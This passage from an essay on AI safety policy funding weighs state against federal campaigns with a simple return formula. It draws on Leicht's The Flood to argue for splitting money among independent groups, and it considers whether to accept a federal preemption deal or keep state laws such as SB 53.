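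These arguments could justify a much lower value for B than the example's 0.6. If B were 0.2, the state campaign would still return about 2.5 times as much as the federal one if it raised the chance of success by ten percentage points. If it raised the chance by three points, the federal campaign would return about a third more.

### The case for splitting the money

A mixed strategy makes more sense as budgets grow. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich as their companies go public, and many of them to spend on AI policy. He doubts that a few existing groups can use the money well. He argues that once a group has won a politician's interest, more money mostly goes into expensive elections, where visible spending provokes the other side. In the formula, Δp would then be smaller for each additional million.

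Leicht recommends several independent groups that appeal to different parties and can support different policies. His essay concentrates on Washington, but the same reasoning applies to states. A modest campaign in Illinois and a Republican-led effort in Congress are less likely to fail for the same reason than two super PACs supporting the same candidate are. However, independent groups may undermine each other, for example if one supports a preemption deal while another runs ads against it.

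According to Leicht, the main safety groups have followed a mixed strategy of using state laws and growing public concern to get better terms from Congress, and rejecting federal deals until the terms improve. Leicht, who liked the June draft, warns that this may scare off legislators who would trade some preemption for strong safety rules.

Each version of Trahan's proposal would preempt less than the one before, so waiting has improved the offer so far. But the floor proposed in November helps only if it becomes law. If rejecting a ceiling this year means that no federal law passes before 2029, a safety donor has to compare two more years of SB 53 and any stronger state laws with the two years of federal audits and enforcement that the deal might have provided.
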